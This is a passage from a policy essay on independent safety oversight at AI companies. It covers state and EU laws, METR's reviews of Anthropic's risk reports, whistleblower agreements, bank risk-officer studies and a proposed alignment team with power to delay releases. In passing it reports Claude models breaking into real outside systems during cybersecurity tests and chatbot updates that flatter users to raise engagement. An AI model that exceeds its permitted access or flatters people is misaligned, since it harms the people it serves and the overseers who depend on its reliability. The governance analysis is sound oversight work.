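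On the more hopeful view, these structures work if they have hard legal powers and their own money. The Scott Trust is the best evidence for this, but the Guardian costs much less to run than an AI company. OpenAI spent $21 billion more than it took in during 2025. An endowment paying 3% a year would need $700 billion to cover that gap, more than 400 times what the Scott Trust has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance. Anthropic's trust has no comparable reserve. The company put about 5% of its shares, worth roughly $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. At 3% a year, the fund would provide $2.2 billion annually, which could finance a great deal of safety research but not the company itself. The trust's own share gives it no claim to that money.

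Legal powers have worked best when someone needed consent for a formal act, such as a sale or a new charter. Laurence Scott couldn't merge the Guardian without the trust's consent, and OpenAI couldn't easily restructure over the objections of two attorneys general. Legal powers were much weaker when people could leave, as Brauchli did with a settlement and OpenAI's staff threatened to do with Microsoft's help.

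A controlling body might therefore do better with a modest power used early than a drastic one saved for a crisis. Employees have an immediate reason to take sides when a chief executive is dismissed, but few would have reason to resign over a three-week delay to one release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order such a delay. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever done so, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

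## Enforcement from outside the company

Because Kolter won't discuss his committee's decisions, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee has ever delayed a release. A company loses little by abandoning a firewall that only it can inspect, because customers will go on trusting the policy on its website even if it skips a test or overrules a reviewer.

Suppose a company would gain G by quietly ignoring its firewall. If outsiders would find out with probability q, and discovery would cost the company C in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, then ignoring the firewall pays when

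G > q·C

In the earlier illustration, a four-week delay to Astra costs the company $150 million. If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding out that the company breached the firewall to avoid that delay, discovery has to cost it more than $3 billion to deter the breach. If they have a 50% chance, the threshold falls to $300 million. Regulators can raise the cost of discovery, C, with fines. Independent reviewers and staff who speak out mainly raise the chance of discovery, q, because they see things the company would not publish. A firewall that nobody can inspect may survive under conscientious executives but lapse under their successors.

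### What the law requires

California's SB 53 was the first US state law to impose broad safety duties on AI developers. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a comparison of AI laws by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, each large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and can be fined for breaking it. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and give risk staff a way to contact its leaders anonymously.

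New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act requires a more detailed framework than SB 53, and developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first law to require yearly outside audits. SB 315 also requires large developers to give monthly updates to any employee who raises a concern and to report such concerns to directors every quarter, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

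The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined and has to show compliance by other means.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
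| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU code comes closest to regulating an internal firewall. Signatories must give appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information to the people who oversee risk. They also commit to a healthy risk culture, for example by keeping risk staff independent and rewarding them for estimating risk correctly. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. The nine days that OpenAI's staff reportedly had to evaluate the original GPT-4o would have fallen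 well short.

A fine of 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $390 million, whereas a single California fine would take back less than 1% of a $150 million gain, even if the company were certain to be caught. Victims can't add to the penalty by suing under the state laws. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out, and the Illinois law rules out private lawsuits. Families can still sue under ordinary liability law, as relatives of some ChatGPT users have.

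### What the law leaves to the company

The state laws leave each company to decide who can stop a release, how much computing power its safety team gets and whether that team's pay depends on sales. Regulators settled the equivalent questions for bank analysts in 2003. SB 53 mostly holds companies to promises they chose to make, which gives them a reason to make vague ones. A company that promises to pause can be fined if it doesn't, but the risk is much lower if it only promises to "consider" pausing. The EU code is vague too, since lawyers can argue for years about which resources are "appropriate".

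The state laws also cover only very large harms. In California, a catastrophic risk means one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. The flattering GPT-4o update would probably not have met that definition. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, so European regulators might have had stronger grounds to act.

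Detection is another weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". That is largely right. The state also receives regular risk summaries, but the company writes them.

Congress could replace the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading labs twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). One safety group objected that the draft would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws,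 but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft is law yet. The power to block a model would deter a company far more than a $1 million fine, because blocking the model would take away the income the company hoped to gain by skipping a test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

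Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. A review published in May (METR, 2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

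The October review was fairly light. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

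METR had much better access for the work it published on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work, which is substantial for an outside review but tiny compared with the research it examined. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI.

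METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This matters for safety because a company that makes two years of progress in one has half as long to find and fix each new problem.

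In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. At that speed, a year's worth of earlier progress takes about 185 days, compared with 182.5 days at double speed. The public statement was defensible, but readers had no way of knowing how close the estimate was to 2.

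In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for investors, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not observations of current ones. METR may have influenced this disclosure, but a company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons not to mislead investors.

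The public can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but keeping such information from rivals is also good for business, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

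Preparing for outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

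### Who pays reviewers and who can end their access

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models. Other AI companies have also given METR access and free use of their models. METR therefore depends more on companies' permission than on their money, because an evaluator that loses access to a lab can evaluate little there.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and said evaluators should own no shares in a company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those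 categories.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the banks they oversee. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the standards for financial auditors, METR might have to withdraw altogether.

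The point about authority is hard to answer. The charge of capture looks weaker now than when Gyges made it in September, because METR has since published findings that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic. They came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had strong reason to want good news. But capture can be gradual. Bank analysts became kinder to banks that might later employ them, and an evaluator's staff could face the same temptation.

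Having several evaluators with different funders would reduce the problem if they could check each other's work, but that is currently difficult. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that evaluators use inconsistent methods and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A more direct remedy would be a legal right of access, paid for by a levy on all large developers. Illinois is already set to charge them the cost of administering its law. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

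### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees don't need a company's permission to learn what happens inside it, so they are often the first to know that a firewall has failed. OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged departing employees like Kokotajlo from telling anyone, because they could lose shares they already owned if they did.

Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, just after Sutskever and Leike resigned. After Altman denied knowing about the threat to vested shares, Vox published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power to take those shares back. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from their promises not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual.

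In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements and to give staff an anonymous way to report risks to directors, regulators and independent experts. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

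OpenAI's quick retreat suggests that publicity can strongly deter a company that competes for scarce researchers. But the agreements had worked without public attention until then, and the public learned of them partly because a few people were willing to risk a lot of money.

California's SB 53 now bans retaliation against staff responsible for managing risk who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and bans contracts that suppress those reports. California also protects all employees who report that their employer has broken the law. Suppose a tester in San Francisco learns that managers skipped a biological weapons test that the company's framework promised. She can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her supervisor or a colleague with power to act. If she calls a reporter instead, SB 53 probably won't protect her. Illinois may protect a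 wider range of disclosures, because its amended whistleblower act doesn't limit who may receive them.

A colleague who thinks the chatbot flatters people too much has a weaker position. Unless the flattery breaks a law or the company's own framework, she has no violation to report, and the harm is probably too diffuse to count as catastrophic. Even a protected employee may find retaliation hard to prove if her manager stops giving her interesting work.

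### Paperwork and secrets

Rules can also produce a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. The Illinois audit is vulnerable to this because it checks whether a developer followed its framework and published the required reports, not whether its models are safe. A company that promised a weak test and ran it could pass. The survey that METR criticized in May might well have passed such an audit, since Anthropic did conduct it and report the results.

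A procedural audit can establish whether the promised test took place and whether someone shortened it to meet a launch date. Under the Illinois law, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer hires the auditor every year, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to report favorably. The 2003 settlement dealt with this better by barring a bank from dismissing its monitor without the SEC staff's approval.

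Secrecy is a harder problem because a detailed account of how a lab speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, and a description of gaps in its security could help thieves. Publishing everything would be reckless, but redaction leaves the public relying on the reviewer's word. Bank regulation partly solves this by letting examiners keep a finding confidential and still order the bank to fix the problem. METR can publish its conclusions but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

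In 2028, Illinois will take a small step toward the banks' arrangement by requiring developers to keep an unredacted copy of each audit, which the state's emergency agency and Attorney General may ask to see. Those offices may not have staff who can understand it, and a state that wants to enforce such a law will have to compete with AI companies to hire people who can.

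## How the parts would combine in an independent alignment team

Until governments can hire people who understand such audits, AI companies will make most of the judgements about their own models' safety. Researchers have proposed several ways to make those judgements more independent. The proposals differ mainly in who could dismiss the reviewers and whether the reviewers could stop a release.

### The main proposals

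Many companies, especially banks, divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI companies. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build the AI models and manage the risks. The second line, typically the risk, legal and compliance teams, advises the first and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors.

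In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of internal auditors familiar with the model said their organization followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether the model reduces risk. Critics say second-line staff work too close to the people who earn the profits and may see only what those people choose to show them.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) concentrates on the third line. A chief risk officer tells the board how dangerous the company's models are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. An auditor might discover, for example, that the company never tests for a danger that its rivals do. Staff who don't trust their managers could also take complaints to the auditors. However, auditors can't stop a release themselves, and Schuett warns that executives often find informal ways to influence them.

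Audits are also slow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, and that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. By a 2024 estimate, AI developers release a major model about every 110 days. Auditors could discover that a company reviews its models badly, but usually too late to help with a particular model.

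In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposes giving safety teams some of the protections of US agencies such as the Federal Reserve. In Caputo's description, the Federal Reserve's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, presidents can remove them only for cause, and the agency funds itself with interest on securities it owns. Caputo would have OpenAI's board ratify the chief executive's appointments to the Safety Advisory Group, protect its members from removal, and set aside money for them that doesn't depend on the company's growth. Executives would still decide on releases, but the board could veto their decisions.

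*Who Can Say No?* (2026) goes further and proposes giving one person the authority to stop certain actions. That person would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Staff would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. This authority would cover very large training runs, releases of models above a stated capability level, and AI agents working outside a secure test environment. The list could easily miss an update that makes an existing model flatter users, because such an update need not make the model more capable.

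Companies also use new models internally before releasing them. For that stage, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a team that supervises internal use and a separate board that makes the final decision.

### What banks' experience with risk officers shows

A simpler proposal is to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. Not every AI company has announced one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, mentions several related jobs but no risk officer. Some banks have had risk officers since the 1990s, so economists can study whether they help.

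The most encouraging evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012). It scored the risk management of 72 US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the six parts of the score covered whether the bank had a risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

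Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger by tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. In simplified form, they estimated

tail risk this year = α + β·(score last year) + γ·(other characteristics) + bank effect + year effect

The bank effect accounts for anything permanent about a bank, such as a cautious culture, and the year effect accounts for events that hit all banks. The estimated β was negative, so a higher score went with lower risk. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with 13.2% lower tail risk the next year, or a bad-day loss of about 4.1% instead of the average 4.7%. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

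These results don't prove that strong risk officers make banks safer. A bank that becomes more cautious might promote its risk officer and cut its risks at the same time, and the bank effect doesn't account for such a change. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by predicting each bank's score from how other banks of similar size had changed theirs after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The link to lower risk remained, but they think both explanations matter in practice. Neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight fully explained the results on its own. The score also doesn't include whether the officer reported to the board, so the results aren't evidence that reporting directly to the board helps.

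*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) offers a cleaner test, because a law had forced some banks to change. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. The study compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. It found no sign that either the committee or the officer reduced risk. One comparison gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it.

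The two findings are compatible if a risk officer's standing matters more than the title. A bank that appoints someone only to satisfy a law may give that person little power. The later study sampled 94 banks, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a finding by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 where the risk officer reported to the board. But share returns are a poor measure of safety, especially for an AI company whose models could harm people who own none of its shares.

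### A design, part by part

NASA assigns a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check software that could endanger astronauts' lives. *Who Can Say No?* cites this practice as evidence that one kind of independence isn't enough. An alignment team would also need several protections, since executives who can't dismiss its head may still be able to cut its computing power. The numbers in the following design are suggestions that no company has tested.

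Only a committee of non-executive directors could appoint or dismiss the team's head, and it could dismiss the head only for stated reasons such as misconduct or incompetence. The drawback is that a mediocre head who had done nothing seriously wrong could stay for years. Executives could get around the rule by leaving the job empty. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to Legal Dive, and it collapsed the following March. A deputy should therefore take over all the head's powers on the day the head leaves. The committee should also have to approve any negotiated departure and any plan to merge the job with another, such as OpenAI's reported plan to combine responsibility for research and safety.

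The head would serve a single five-year term, and so would have no reason to please whoever decides on reappointments. A term as long as the Federal Reserve's would be risky in a field where expertise can become outdated within a few years. Executives could still influence the head by hinting at a well-paid product job afterwards. The company could rule out such jobs for two years after the term ends, though this would put off some good candidates.

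The board would set the team's budget and computing power three years ahead, as a fixed minimum or a share of the company's current capacity, whichever is larger. The minimum protects the team if the company shrinks, and the share keeps it from falling behind if the company grows. At a company that spends $20 billion a year on computing, a 3% share would cost $600 million a year. Managers could reduce the share's value by counting product work as safety research, or by giving the team old chips at off-peak hours. The team should therefore control its own allocation, and auditors should check the computer logs to see whether it received what the board promised.

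Team members would receive fixed cash salaries, high enough to compete with offers of shares. Managers could evade this rule too, by promising shares to a cooperative researcher who later moves to a product team. The two-year restriction should therefore cover senior reviewers as well as the head.

The head of the team could delay a release by up to ten working days by signing a written finding, and only the board committee could lift the delay early or extend it. This power would cover new internal uses of unreleased models and any change to a model or its system prompt that reaches more than 1% of users. A threshold based on the number of users would cover changes that make a model flatter users, which a threshold based on capability would probably miss. Delays would cost the company revenue, and some would turn out to be unnecessary. A product manager might avoid review by splitting a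 launch into several small experiments run at once, so the company should add up all the users who receive the same version. The team should also have a guaranteed minimum time with the final version before any release, so that it isn't handed a model the night before launch.

If the committee overruled the head, it would have to send the finding and its own reasons within five working days to a body outside management, such as a foundation, a trust or a regulator. People harmed by the model might later obtain this record in court. That legal risk would give the committee a reason to be careful, but it would also give executives a reason to discourage written findings. Executives could also press the team to soften a finding before anyone has to overrule it, much as Meta's enforcement staff scaled back a proposal before the growth staff could object. The outside body should therefore receive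 the team's first signed finding and every later change to it, even if the team eventually approves the release.

Finally, inspectors would check a random sample of releases each year, including those the team had approved. Gomez and colleagues favor having an employee serve as head of audit and bring in outside specialists for particular jobs. The employee can handle the most sensitive information, while the specialists add expertise and credibility. The inspectors should repeat some of the team's tests as well as read its documents, because written policies don't guarantee good practice. Equifax, a credit bureau, had written policies for handling security incidents in 2017 but failed to fix known weaknesses that hackers then exploited. Inspections take up staff time and create some risk of leaks. Executives could weaken inspections by choosing a friendly inspector or a narrow subject, so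 the board committee should choose both.

The design also requires the alignment team to separate development from testing. Researchers who develop a training method to reduce flattery, for example, can work closely with the product engineers, but other members of the team should test whether it worked.

### One flattering update

Suppose a company tests a chatbot update on some of its users, and daily return visits rise by 2%. The sales department wants to release it this week. The alignment team gives the old and new versions the same 1,000 messages in which people describe bad plans. The old version praises 80 of the plans and the new one praises 140, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

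| Day | Without the design | With the design |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The product team reports the rise in visits. Sales asks for a release on Thursday. | The product team reports the rise and gives the alignment team the final version, without mentioning the sales deadline. |
| Tuesday | The alignment team finds the flattery and describes it in a staff chat channel. | The alignment team finds the flattery. Its head signs the finding and delays the release. |
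| Wednesday | The executive in charge of both research and safety decides that it is a matter of tone. | One member of the team learns what a delay would cost and discusses repairs with the engineers. The chief executive appeals to the board committee. |
| Thursday | The company releases the update. | The committee questions the head of the team and the chief executive. |
| Friday | Some users complain, and the company starts to investigate. | The committee upholds or lifts the delay and records its reasons. |

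At a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a 2% increase in visits is worth about $15 million a week if revenue rises in proportion. That is probably an overestimate, since many subscribers pay the same however often they visit. A delay of a week or two is therefore fairly cheap.

Suppose the committee upholds the delay, and the engineers remove the training reward that seems to have caused the flattery. The repaired version praises 85 of the bad plans, and return visits are up by only 0.5%. Most of the original rise apparently came from flattery. Giving it up costs the company 1.5% of its revenue, or about $600 million a year on the same assumption. This loss is much larger than the cost of the delay, and it continues indefinitely. The team's power to delay won't achieve much if executives can wait ten days and then release the flattering version, so the committee would have to be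 willing to reject that version permanently.

If the committee instead lifts the delay, the company can release the update on Friday, only a day later than sales wanted. This firewall would then have eroded by the test used for the others. But the outside body would receive the finding and the committee's reasons within a week, and could ask about them long before a lawsuit or leak made them public.

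Without the design, the company might still correct its mistake, as OpenAI did within days when users complained about GPT-4o's flattery. But that depends on the flattery being obvious enough for users to notice and dislike. A model that flatters more mildly could remain in use for years because people enjoy it, and the design would make the most difference in such cases.

### Objections

Engineers may stop talking to a team that can delay releases. The company can guarantee the team access to models and test results, but not candid conversations over lunch. Embedding some of the team's researchers with the engineers would preserve part of that contact. The power to delay could also encourage engineers to consult the team early, since a model's flattery is easier to fix during training than in launch week, or it could lead them to hide problems. Schuett expects product staff to be wary of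 internal auditors at first and to trust them more over time, which seems plausible for an alignment team that also helps to find solutions.

Another danger is that the team will block too much. Its members would get the blame for approving a dangerous model, but few people would ever hear about a harmless one that they had delayed. Fixed pay doesn't remove this bias. Suppose the team reviews 40 updates a year and wrongly delays four of them by two weeks each. If each update is worth $15 million a week, the mistakes cost

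4 × 2 × $15 million = $120 million

a year, or 0.3% of the company's revenue. That seems a reasonable price if the team also catches one or two seriously harmful updates, though mistakes about a major new model would cost more. The ten-day limit keeps any one mistake small unless the committee repeats it. The committee should also review past delays each year to see which ones the evidence later justified.

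Caputo raises a broader version of this objection, that every bit of friction leaves less time and money for delivering AI's benefits. Caputo still favors independence because an AI company's profit motive can conflict with the public interest. I think the case for independence is strongest for decisions where a short delay matters little and the harm is hard to reverse, and weakest for small changes that the company can undo in minutes.

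The most troubling objection is that the team could make a careless company look responsible. Banks provide some evidence for this. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Hines and Peters found that voluntary risk committees at financial institutions were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks took more risk, as judged by their use of derivatives, after hiring a chief risk officer. They attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks elsewhere. An AI company's executives might similarly worry less about a model because they assume the alignment team will catch any problem.

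Publishing a few numbers would make it harder for the company to keep the team just for appearances. Each year the company could report how many releases the team reviewed, how many it delayed and how often the committee overruled it. A report of no delays could mean that no release needed delaying or that the team was too timid, and the inspectors' random sample could help show which.

### What one company can do alone

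A single company could adopt nearly all of this design on its own. OpenAI already has a board-level committee that can halt a release. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could start to meet that standard by publishing how often the committee has delayed a release.

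A company that adopts the design voluntarily can also abandon it. It could make this harder by writing the team's protections into its charter and requiring an outside body's consent to change them. It could also sign multi-year contracts with its inspectors. These steps would protect the team from a new chief executive or a bad quarter, but probably not from a determined board that also controls the outside body.

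Other parts need rivals to cooperate. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that AI companies pay evaluators from a shared fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it examines. One company can't create such a fund. A ten-day delay does little for competitors, but a company that gives up flattery permanently may lose users to chatbots that still flatter them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut any company that spends more on safety, which puts pressure on all of them to spend less. A common flattery test with a limit that every company had to meet would remove much of that disadvantage.

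Only a law can give inspectors a right of access that the company can't withdraw, or create a public authority that can block a release when the board won't. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that AI companies currently have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions. The EU's code of practice is a possible starting point. According to Gomez and colleagues, it requires companies to put someone in charge of checking their risk management and reporting the results to the board, but lets each company choose who does it. European regulators could add a rule that executives may not appoint, pay or dismiss that person.
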